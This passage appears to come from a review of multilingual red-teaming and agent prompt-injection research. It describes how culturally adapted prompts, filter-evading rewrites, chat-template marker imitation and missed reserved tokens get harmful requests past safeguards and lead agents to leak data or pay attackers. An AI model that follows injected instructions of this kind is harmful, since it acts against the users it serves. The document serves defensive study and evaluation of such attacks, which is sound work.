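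An experiment can separate the effects of language, culture and specificity only if it changes one at a time. When researchers translate a prompt but keep its setting, culture cannot explain a difference in results, although translation errors might. Culture is a reasonable explanation if they keep the language and replace an American agency with an equally specific Korean one. Adding local details to a prompt that had none changes both culture and specificity, so to separate the two, researchers would also have to test the original prompt with a similar amount of American detail.

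### Matched pairs in four Asian languages

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared translation with cultural adaptation in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The same Google model turned harmful English requests from existing test sets into 500 direct translations and 500 adapted prompts for each language. Each translation was paired with an adapted prompt, and the pairs covered 12 categories of harm. For the adapted prompts, the model drew on news articles, legal information and online discussions collected by local experts, who also reviewed the results.

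The team sent the prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer broke a safety policy. It also scored the prompts for plausibility, fit with their category of harm, and cultural depth. The table gives the average attack success rate across the four models, followed by the scores for translated and adapted prompts.

| Language | Success, translated | Success, adapted | Plausibility (0–5) | Category fit (0–5) | Cultural depth (0–3) |
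|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 4.22 / 4.80 | 4.17 / 4.62 | 0.04 / 1.74 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 2.84 / 4.37 | 3.24 / 4.61 | 0.42 / 1.89 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 3.08 / 4.26 | 4.17 / 4.31 | 0.07 / 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 4.49 / 4.88 | 4.32 / 4.80 | 0.15 / 2.51 |

Adaptation raised the success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 was usually the most resistant to translated prompts but had the largest average increase. In Khmer, its rate more than doubled, from 15.6% to 34.2%. Models from local developers can also be vulnerable. EXAONE 3.5, from the Korean company LG, gave harmful answers to 25.4% of the translated Korean prompts and 35.8% of the adapted ones.

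Choi and colleagues conclude that translated tests systematically underestimate risk. Attack success rose consistently with the adapted prompts, but these prompts also scored higher on plausibility and category fit. The category-fit score depends on how many expected elements a prompt contains, such as a target or a method, so it partly measures detail. In Japanese, the average fit of the toxic-language prompts rose from 0.56 to 4.25, and that of the sexual-content prompts from 1.43 to 4.83. These categories also had the two largest increases in attack success in Japanese, at 14.1 and 20.0 points. Much of that increase may come from making vague prompts clearer.

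Category fit cannot explain all the increases, though. In Thai, it fell in five of the 12 categories, sometimes only slightly, yet attack success rose in all five, by between 3.3 and 20.3 points. Plausibility also rose in those five categories and could have contributed. But in the Khmer prompts about bias and hate, attack success rose by 24.4 points while plausibility stayed at 4.98 and category fit rose only from 4.55 to 4.82. The local content may have caused that increase, or the prompts may have gained detail that neither score measures.

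Cultural depth does not predict the size of the effect well either. Thai prompts gained the least depth but had the largest increase in attack success. Khmer prompts gained the most depth and had the third-largest increase. For Korean prompts about misinformation, depth rose from 0.07 to 1.83, but attack success fell by 15.5 points, the largest of four decreases among the 48 combinations of language and category.

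Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within each one. Translations of the same English requests should fit their category about equally well in any language, but the translated toxic-language prompts scored 4.73 in Korean and 0.56 in Japanese. Either the teams for different languages started from different requests or GPT-4.1 scored them inconsistently. Choi and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4.1's scores or verdicts.

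The design also limits which cultural harms the test can include. Every adapted prompt began as an English request, so a harm with no English counterpart could appear only if the local material happened to introduce it.

### African settings in English and in African languages

*TukaBench* includes the adapted prompts in English, which allows a comparison that Choi and colleagues could not make. It also covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The following attack success rates are averages over nine models, calculated from the published results for requests without jailbreak text. The second row covers seven African languages (six for one model).

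| Language of the prompt | Western setting | African setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| African languages | 15.3% | 20.5% |

The rate rose for every model when English prompts were given an African setting. It went from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2, from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o. The language stayed the same, so it cannot have caused the increase.

Using African languages instead of English raised the rate of harmful answers by 9.5 percentage points for prompts with a Western setting, but by only 3.5 points for prompts adapted to an African setting. Most of the smaller increase came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate rose from 17% to 38%. Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer harmful answers to the adapted prompts in African languages than in English. Adding the separate effects of language and setting would therefore overestimate their combined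 effect.

The increase in English may be an effect of culture, but the change in the requests could also explain it. *TukaBench* counts an answer as a deflection if it neither refuses nor gives harmful help. In English, deflections rose from 1.8% to 7.0% after adaptation. These models handle English well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the deflections. The requests in some adapted prompts may have been less clearly harmful, as in the one about Ugandan schools.

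Writers in Nigeria composed a second set of African prompts, 343 in all, without seeing the American ones. The nine models gave harmful answers to 22.5% of the Nigerian prompts in English. The researchers see cultural grounding as the common factor behind the results for both sets. But they had removed prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which made the Nigerian set harder regardless of its cultural content, so the results don't settle whether cultural grounding was the cause.

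The African-language figures are also uncertain because GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, agreed with the majority of native speakers on 65% of the answers they checked, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili.

Smaller rewrites may have little effect, as the nearly equal refusal probabilities for LoDNA's literal and localised prompts suggest.

### A Korean experiment with the opposite result

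*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and setting separately and kept the level of detail more nearly constant. The team, from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, assembled 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, covering weapons, political violence, crime and the leaking of sensitive information. Each task has a harmful prompt, usually with a jailbreak tactic such as role-play, and a harmless prompt on a similar topic.

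Of these tasks, 565 had no local references, so they were only translated into Korean. The other 670 came in four versions, combining an American or Korean setting with English or Korean text. Native Korean speakers, who were not allowed to use AI tools, replaced American agencies, places and people with Korean ones of similar function and scale.

Three LLM judges assessed each answer against up to seven yes-or-no criteria, written for that task and weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. The score for one answer is:

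risk score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria × 100

A refusal scores 0. An answer that meets the first two of three criteria, weighted 1, 2 and 3, scores 3 ÷ 6 × 100, or 50. Unlike an attack success rate, this score reflects how harmful an answer is.

Across 14 models, changing the language from English to Korean lowered the average risk score by about 10 points, and changing the setting from American to Korean lowered it by about 4 more. With English prompts, all 14 models scored lower when the setting was Korean. Changing the language had the largest effect on Mistral Large 3, at 28 points, while Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro did not become safer in Korean. The lower scores in Korean settings contradicted Lee and colleagues' hypothesis that local settings would get past safeguards designed for Western scenarios.

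The two effects overlapped in the Korean models K-EXAONE and Kanana 2. In both, the reduction from using Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was also Korean. No other model, including the other two Korean ones, showed such an interaction after correction for multiple tests.

Part of the reduction comes from general caution, since models refused more often in Korean and some refused harmless prompts about twice as often. But 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did not refuse.

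Another possible explanation is that translation spoiled jailbreak wording that worked well in English, since experts had refined the harmful prompts on mainly American models. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a short, direct request. The models then complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points.

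That small average combines opposite effects. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two hardly changed. The test of direct requests measured compliance instead of the risk score, which partly explains the fall from 10 points to 0.9. The reversal in the open models is stronger evidence than this fall that complex jailbreak text had hidden a weakness in Korean. It also fits the earlier finding that translation made disguised requests less effective and direct ones more effective.

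For Korean settings, Choi and colleagues found more harmful answers, while Lee and colleagues found fewer. The way each team adapted its prompts may explain much of this difference. Choi and colleagues used a model to add local material to requests with almost no cultural content. Lee and colleagues had translators replace American references with comparable Korean ones. If added detail makes models more likely to comply, only the first method would raise attack success.

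Specificity is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Choi and colleagues used small open models and covered ordinary harms such as discrimination. Lee and colleagues used mostly larger models, covered only security topics, and included jailbreak text that had worked on American models. A direct test would add Korean details to one version of the first experiment's English requests and equally specific American details to another.

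### Local disinformation

Translated tests cover false news stories especially poorly, because these stories depend on local politicians, conflicts and events. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,815 articles in English, Spanish and Hindi from fact-checking sites in the United States and India. When all the claims were grouped by similarity, 95% of the groups came mostly from one language and one country. Even the English-language claims from India were clearly separate from the American ones. A translated American test would therefore omit most of the false stories that circulate in India.

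The team then sorted the claims for each combination of language and country separately, into 501 recurring stories in total. They tested whether four models, all versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, would write posts spreading these stories. For several of the models, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in every language and country. The two Llama models resisted Spanish requests better than English ones, the opposite of what one would expect if safeguards were strongest in English.

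These high rates do not show that local stories are easier to get past a model, because the team did not test American stories translated for India and kept rewriting the requests until a judge rated them as harmful. The results do provide some evidence that detail helps, since requests based on a group of related claims succeeded 14% more often on average than those based on a single claim, across the same range of languages and countries.

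Human reviewers largely confirmed the LLM judge's verdicts. In a sample of 200 answers, agreement between the judge and two reviewers was 0.96 for the United States, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. It was lower for India (0.65) because one reviewer was much stricter than the other.

### Local rules

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters can apply rules written for a particular African country and subject. Its material originally came from 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. The experts had written 8,091 questions for Google's Amplify Initiative.

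GPT-5 used a subset of the English questions to write sets of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. For each set, two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The team translated the rules and conversations into African languages with Google Translate, and kept ten of the languages after discarding poor translations. They asked 15 models to detect the violations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of these models.

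| Model | All in English | Only the conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

All three columns use the same African setting, so the drops in score from left to right reflect language and translation, not culture. For DeepSeek, most of the drop came from translating the conversations, and translating the rules as well made little further difference. The scores are only roughly comparable because the team discarded more items in some languages than in others.

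Differences within the English column cannot be due to language. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies the rules it is given, scored 97.3, while Llama Guard 3, which uses a fixed list of harms, scored 50.2. A filter with a fixed list can miss a violation of a local rule even in a language it processes well. But CultureGuard also has fixed categories and scored 86.8 in English, so the lack of local rules does not fully explain Llama Guard 3's low score.

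Abdullahi and colleagues argue that models do worse on subjects that depend on local norms. In English, the average error rate was 6.5% for politics and government and 6.3% for culture and religion, compared with 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education. The order fits their argument, but the differences are only about a percentage point.

The test may also make local rules look easier to apply than they are, because language models wrote the rules and the violations, although experts wrote the questions. A filter that scores 98 in English can apply explicit rules to conversations written by other models, but it might still miss a local slur or an unwritten custom that GPT-5 did not include.

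## Payloads fitted to the target's software

An attacker who knows something about an application can also fit a payload to the software around the model. This knowledge, called system-awareness, can concern the model, the user, the agent's tools, the user's task or the format in which text reaches the model. In experiments, using the correct names of the user and the model barely improved an attack, while imitating the text format often raised its success rate by tens of percentage points.

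### The names of the user and the model

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace in which agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat. It pairs 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The standard attack hides a message in the result of a tool call. The message claims to come from the user and addresses the model directly. The team tested versions of this message on GPT-4o that gave the names of the user and model correctly, gave wrong names or left them out.

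*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in AgentDojo's simulated bank. The injections were instructions to email out personal data the agent had seen while working on the user's task. The table shows the attack success rates on GPT-4o.

| Names in the injection | AgentDojo, 2024 | Repetition, 2025 |
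|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the first experiment, getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 629 cases, which could be chance. Getting one name wrong roughly halved the success rate. At these rates, an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of the user's name before it was worth including. Keeping the names secret is therefore a weak defence, because an attacker who doesn't know them can leave them out with almost no drop in success.

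In the repetition, correct names appear to help more and wrong names to hurt less. But if Alizadeh and colleagues used the same 64 cases as in their main test (16 tasks with four injections each), each case accounts for about 1.6 percentage points, and the results differ from the baseline by only one to three cases. The 95% confidence interval around the baseline would run from about 6% to 23%, which includes every other result in the column. The repetition therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the large penalty for a wrong name.

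The data the injection requested mattered far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the injection requested personal details but no password, and in none when it requested only the password. An attacker would therefore benefit more from knowing which data a model is unlikely to disclose than from knowing the model's name.

### Learning about the target by trial and error

An attacker who starts with no inside information can still learn from which attempts succeed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this process. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, with a general description of the kinds of defence that an agent might have. All it learned about the actual target was how many times each version had worked. The team compared the results with AgentDojo's fixed message. These are the success rates against GPT-4o-mini with four different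 defences:

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences from tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences from tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results without injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

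An operator who had tested PIGuard only with the fixed message would have concluded that it stopped every attack. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and PIGuard removed nearly all of the fixed message from the bill. The adapted message looked like ordinary billing information and had no sentence that read as an instruction, so PIGuard left it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

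Adaptation helped the injections get past defences but did not make them stronger in general. With no defence in place, the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, slightly less often than the fixed one (about 59%, calculated from the published results by type of task). One reason is that the program had to produce something different from the texts it started with.

Part of that advantage may have come from better starting material rather than from anything the program learned about the target. The program began with several existing attacks, some more sophisticated than AgentDojo's message. It reached 26.0% against PIGuard after only two rounds, and doubling the usual six rounds to twelve raised the rate only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

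Ma and colleagues also tested whether inside knowledge of the defence would help the program. When they gave it the reason for each failure and PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It had concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that was less effective at directing the agent. But this result reflects the behaviour of one automated attacker more than the value of inside knowledge. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), which Ma and colleagues cite, attackers with full knowledge of the defences and ample computing power got success rates back above 90% against many of them.

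The defence may also contribute little to a low success rate. The fixed message worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter in front of that model would have looked nearly perfect. To measure a filter's effect, an operator needs to test the agent with and without it, using attacks that sometimes succeed without the filter.

### What a filter costs in normal use

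PIGuard scored perfectly against the fixed attack, but it also kept agents from completing many ordinary tasks. With no attack under way, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the most capable model that Ma and colleagues tested, completed 89.5% of these tasks without the filter and 54.4% with it. The filter deletes any sentence it flags as suspicious, and some of those sentences contain information the agent needs, such as the payment instructions in a bill.

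In return, the operator got only partial protection. Adapted attacks still succeeded against the filtered DeepSeek agent 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% of the time in the banking tasks. The fixed attack succeeded less often than that against the same agent without the filter.

The loss depends on the model and the tasks, but it was not limited to DeepSeek. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced normal performance by a quarter to a half on every model in the main comparison. A filter's detection rate is therefore of little use unless we also know what share of ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

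### Requests that leave the decision to a document

In AutoDojo, the attacker does not know what the user will ask, only which document the agent is likely to read. How much this matters depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups:

- In a fully specified request, the user names the action and all its details, such as a change of address with the new address written out.
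- In a request with open details, the user names the action but leaves something to a document, such as the amount and recipient of a bill.
- In a request with an open action, the user leaves the choice of action to the document, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when it left the action open. This is probably because an injected instruction conflicts with a precise request but fits a vague one. If the user has told the agent to follow a list, for example, an item added by the attacker looks like part of the task. The attacker then needs to know very little about the user's task, and a filter that detects instructions has nothing unusual to flag.

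The figure for open actions comes from only four user tasks, which make up 24 cases. A second set of tests had 12 such tasks in three groups. The pattern was the same for software development and shopping, but everyday errands showed no clear order, as the agent tended to take similar steps whatever the request. The pattern largely disappeared with defences that limit which actions an agent may take instead of looking for suspicious text.

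Alizadeh and colleagues found a related effect after they expanded the banking tests to 48 tasks. Attacks that tried to extract personal data succeeded more often when the user's task involved looking up account data or checking authorisation, and less often when it involved making a payment. Injections seem to work better when they resemble what the agent is already doing.

### Moving an attack to another agent framework

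The same model can run in different agent frameworks, the programs that give it tools and return the results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attacks survive a change of framework. The study first tested attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent, where the model does everything through terminal commands. It then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents that offer separate tools for separate jobs. The model, the task and the attack stayed the same.

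Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. With GPT-4o-mini, the same 90 attacks worked again at rates of 22.2% and 17.8% in the two commercial frameworks, a difference too small to tell the frameworks apart.

Fitting an attack to the framework probably explains only part of the other 78%. The test included only attacks that had already succeeded once, and since agents do not behave identically on every run, some would have failed on a second attempt even in the original framework. Some agents also performed poorly in the new framework, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the file that contains the injection. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack across the full set of tests in Mini-SWE-Agent.

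The attacks succeeded less often after the framework changed, but nobody had rewritten them for the new software. An attacker with a few rounds of feedback might recover some of the lost success, as happened with the filters, so changing frameworks may not be a lasting defence. The experiment does show that a test result depends on both the model and the framework, so an operator who reads that a model resisted nearly all injections should ask which framework it was running in.

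### How chat templates give text authority

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The chat template's markers separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's answers and the tool results. Without these markers, the model would have trouble distinguishing the end of a web page from the start of the user's next message.

Many of these markers are reserved tokens, single entries in the model's vocabulary that have no other use. During the training that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant, they appear only at real boundaries, and the model learns to treat the text after certain markers as instructions. If a tool result contains the characters of such a marker, the model may read the text after it as a new message from the operator or user and give it the same authority. In *ChatInject* (2025), injections written as multi-turn conversations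 succeeded 13.8% of the time on average, and 45.6% of the time when they also imitated the target model's template.

Whether such an imitation succeeds could depend on the marker's characters or on the reserved token itself. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The tokenizer can convert those characters into the reserved token or split them into ordinary fragments like any other text. Both versions decode to exactly the same characters, so a log of the conversation would look identical. The operator, who controls the tokenizer, can decide which version the model receives, even though the attacker controls the characters.

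The team tested both versions on open models with 400 cases in which a tool result contained an instruction for the agent to take a harmful action. For comparison, they wrote the speakers' roles in plain words without markers.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary fragments | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
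| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

In the first three models, the attack's success depended mostly on the reserved tokens. Splitting a marker also makes the text longer, which might itself disturb the model, so the team added the same number of tokens elsewhere and left the markers intact. This changed the success rate by less than two points.

Qwen3-8B was different because it could recognise the imitation from the characters alone, apparently by reasoning about the text before acting. With this reasoning switched off, the success rate with ordinary fragments fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly. The fall suggests that more reasoning can help an attack as well as a defence.

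The effect also appeared when agents carried out whole tasks. In AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if it achieves the attacker's goal, the reserved tokens raised the success rate by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. In the simpler test, the increases were 8.1 and 18.0 points after correcting for the longer text. The other three models showed a much larger effect in that test, so the AgentDojo results for the two Qwen models may understate the effect on the others in whole tasks.

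### Markers that the standard setting misses

Many operators run open models with software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. Its tokenizers have a setting that splits reserved markers into ordinary fragments when they appear in text. Turning it on for untrusted text should remove much of the danger, but it splits only the tokens that a model's configuration file lists as special. The markers that open and close tool calls and tool results are often on a different list, so the setting leaves them intact.

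Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 tokenizer configurations. The setting missed markers of this kind in 33 of these configurations, which 255 of the models use. Imitations built only from the missed markers still gained 9.4 to 19.9 points from being reserved tokens. The gap affects tool results, which is where indirect injections arrive. The software gives no error message, so an operator may believe that the setting covers every marker.

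One obvious repair is to call the tokenizer's inner component directly, which bypasses the part that recognises markers. This also skips the steps that prepare the text, so the result loses some accents and all emoji. Plain English characters, which a developer would probably use in a test, still look correct. In Yoruba or Vietnamese, where accents distinguish words, the repair could change the meaning of a user's message. Zhan and colleagues instead process trusted and untrusted text separately, and disable only marker recognition for the untrusted text.

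Even a correct repair does not stop an attacker who adapts. The team tried more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers on each model, and the best brought the attack success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence. On Llama, attacks succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% without it. The most successful substitutes were usually ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly to the marker. Splitting the markers is still worthwhile because it weakens simple imitations with little downside, but it does not train the model to treat tool results as untrusted.

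These findings apply to operators who run open models themselves. A company that sells access to a closed model controls the tokenizer, and some services reject text that contains reserved markers. Customers generally cannot check how such a service handles reserved markers.

### Decode and normalise before checking

The problem with markers is a new form of an old problem in web security. A web address can contain encoded characters. If a filter searches the address for the name of a forbidden folder before the server decodes it, the filter misses the encoded name and the server opens the folder. Both programs work as intended, but they read the same input differently. The remedy is to decode the text completely, check the result, and pass on exactly what was checked. If a later program decodes the text again, the new result needs another check.

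Ordinary writing creates the same difficulty, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often has several ways to store what looks like the same text. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unless software first normalises the text, a filter might recognise a word in one form and miss it in the other, even though the model can interpret both. An application should therefore normalise text before filtering it and send the model that normalised version.

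Normalisation has limits, especially in an application that serves several languages. It does not merge the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical, because they are different letters. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with its Latin counterpart would garble Russian. Stripping out invisible characters would remove one hiding place for a payload, but Persian and several Indian scripts use such characters to control how letters join. It is safer for the filter to examine both the normalised text and a more heavily simplified copy, while the model receives only the normalised text.

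The web-security rule does not cover reserved tokens. Even when a filter and a model receive identical characters, correctly decoded and normalised, the model's tokenizer can turn some of them into a reserved token that the filter treats as ordinary text. For untrusted text, the operator therefore also has to check the tokens that reach the model.

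## Agents whose users do not write in English

An agent may handle several languages within one task. For example, when a user asks in Swahili to have a bill paid, the agent reads an invoice in English, calls tools with English names and reasons in English before it answers in Swahili. A misunderstanding at any of these points can lead to a harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only text, which the user can ignore. Refusal rates for chatbots are therefore a poor guide to an agent's safety in the same language.

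### How agents use English

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether agents take the same steps when a task is written in another language. They gave eight models ordinary tasks in up to 41 languages and a choice of five tools, including one for translation. The software recorded the tool calls without executing them.

Agents do not always repeat their own steps even within one language, so the team ran each task twice in each language and calculated:

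policy retention = similarity between languages ÷ similarity between two runs in the same language

For Llama 4 Maverick, these similarities were about 0.64 and 0.90, which gives a retention of 71%. The four larger models in the main comparison all had retention between 71% and 73% when they always chose the most likely next word. When word choice was partly random, retention ranged from 79% to 92%, mainly because the models repeated their own steps less reliably.

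The 71% retention figure understates how much language changes an agent's steps. Even sequences of steps from unrelated tasks agree more than half the time by chance, and correcting for this makes retention about five times lower.

Translation into English appears to explain part of this. The same four models used the translation tool first in between 43% and 84% of non-English tasks. Their reasoning was almost entirely in plain Latin characters even when the task was in an Indian script, which suggests that they reasoned in English. When Mukherjee and colleagues told two models to reason in the language of the task, each did so in under 1% of the runs with non-Latin scripts, even though one of them, Sarvam-M, specialises in Indian languages.

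Having a translation tool may have encouraged these models to translate, but newer agents also tend to drift into English. *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in 23 languages. It examined 2,000 runs in which an agent had strayed from the user's language, and 91.2% of the switches were to English. Many were short remarks before a tool call.

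An agent that translates a request first can lose a condition such as "only if the bill is overdue". English requests skip this step, so a test in English cannot reveal the problem. A guard that checks the agent's tool calls may also have to compare a Swahili request with the agent's English reasoning.

### Translating only the request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measures how translating a user's request affects guards' verdicts. The researchers, from the security company Kontext, built a test set called LinguaGuardBench from 1,220 steps that agents had taken in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, 868 labelled safe and 352 unsafe. They translated the 58 user requests behind these steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else in English. The proposed action stayed the same, so a guard's verdict should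 not have changed.

Guards can also change their verdicts because of different wording or random variation. The team therefore reworded the requests in English in six ways and made a "placebo" version that changed only the spacing. GLM 5.2 changed 6.6% of its verdicts in German and 6.1% with the placebo, so translation added only about half a percentage point. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili and 1.6% with the placebo, a difference of 10.5 points.

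The experiment included 19 guards, but one was a control that did not receive the request, one had no results for translated requests, and one blocked too few steps to be useful. Among the nine usable guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation added an average of 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic. English rewording added at most 1.4 points for any general-purpose model. The effect of translation was usually larger in languages with fewer resources, but Amharic was also the only language in a non-Latin script, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of script from that of resources.

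### False blocks and missed attacks

A guard can err by blocking a safe step or by missing an unsafe one. The share of unsafe steps it blocks is its recall. The table shows results for six guards in English and how they changed, in percentage points, when the request was in Amharic.

| Guard | Safe steps blocked, English | Change in Amharic | Unsafe steps blocked, English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
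| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +1.8 | 89.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +2.8 | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35.0% | +0.2 | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +5.0 | 97.7% | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −1.4 | 54.0% | −7.4 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps after translation. Nemotron 3.5 would block about 3,380 of 10,000 harmless calls in English and 500 more in Amharic, which would make it impractical for most operators in either language. The results for TS-Guard, a model trained to check agents' actions, may matter more in practice. It would block about 710 of 10,000 harmless calls in English and 1,070 in German, an increase of about half.

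Recall fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest drop was in Nemotron Nano 9B, from 54.0% in English to 46.6% in Amharic. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the link between size and type of error as a tendency with exceptions.

A guard's recall in English may predict whether it loses recall in other languages better than its size does. The four guards with reported losses were the four usable guards with the lowest recall in English, between 41% and 86%. AgentDoG, with only 4 billion parameters, lost no recall in any language, but it blocked 67% of the safe steps in English. A guard that strict can become somewhat more lenient without missing an attack. The larger open guards also had high recall and many false blocks in English, which could explain why they lost no recall.

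The large commercial models were the most stable. Claude Sonnet 5's error rates changed by at most half a point in German, French and Turkish, the only languages it was tested in. GLM 5.2's largest change was in false blocks, which fell by 1.1 points.

The four guards built for agents changed their verdicts most often. Translation increased the rate of changed verdicts by an average of 2.5 points in French and 6.3 in Swahili and Amharic. These changes were not always harmful, since ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe steps in all five languages and its recall stayed steady.

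Changes in error rates can greatly understate how many of a guard's verdicts change. In Amharic, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed about 135 of its 1,220 verdicts, but it blocked only about 17 more steps because most of the changes cancelled out. Individual users can still notice the difference. TS-Guard blocked 3 of the 26 steps when a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in English, and 24 when the same request was in Turkish. This one request accounted for nearly a fifth of the guard's changed verdicts in Turkish.

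There are only 58 requests, so a few unusual ones can affect the averages considerably. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge, because they were calculated as if the 589 agent runs were independent, although many share a request.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the changed verdicts. Some guards may react to a mismatch between the translated request and the agent's English restatement of it. For TS-Guard, translation added 4.1 points on steps where the earlier text repeated most of the request and 2.4 points on the others. Other guards may treat a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself. For Nemotron 3.5, translation added 1.8 points where the earlier text repeated the request and 2.8 points where it did not. The researchers had predicted only the pattern seen in Nemotron 3.5, and they devised both explanations after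 seeing the results. Translating the agent's reasoning as well would test the first explanation. If it is correct, the problem could be common, because agents often reason in English.

In an indirect injection, the request comes from an honest user, so these results do not mean that an attacker can simply choose a language that weakens the guard. However, an attacker could target people who use a language in which the guard misses more attacks.

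### A guard that did not need the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard, and translation hardly ever changed its verdicts, which did not depend on the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the same model without the request as a control, its verdicts matched those of the normal version in all 3,660 comparisons.

The request made no difference to the guard's verdicts on this test set, but this does not prove the paper's conclusion that the guard does not read the request. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's reasoning or earlier text already contained most of the request's main words. The guard could often infer the task from this text, or recognise an attack without knowing the task.

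In other situations, a guard needs to know what the user requested. For example, when an agent is about to send €500 to a new account, the guard should allow the payment if the user asked for it, but block it if the instruction came from an email that the agent was supposed to summarise. The test therefore cannot show whether Gemini would interpret a Swahili request correctly when the verdict depended on it. An operator could check this with pairs of tasks in which the same tool call is right for one request and wrong for another.

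Gemini 3.8 Flash also produced the translations, which could have given it an advantage over the other guards. However, the results were identical without the request, so this is unlikely to explain its stability.

### Users who ask for harmful actions

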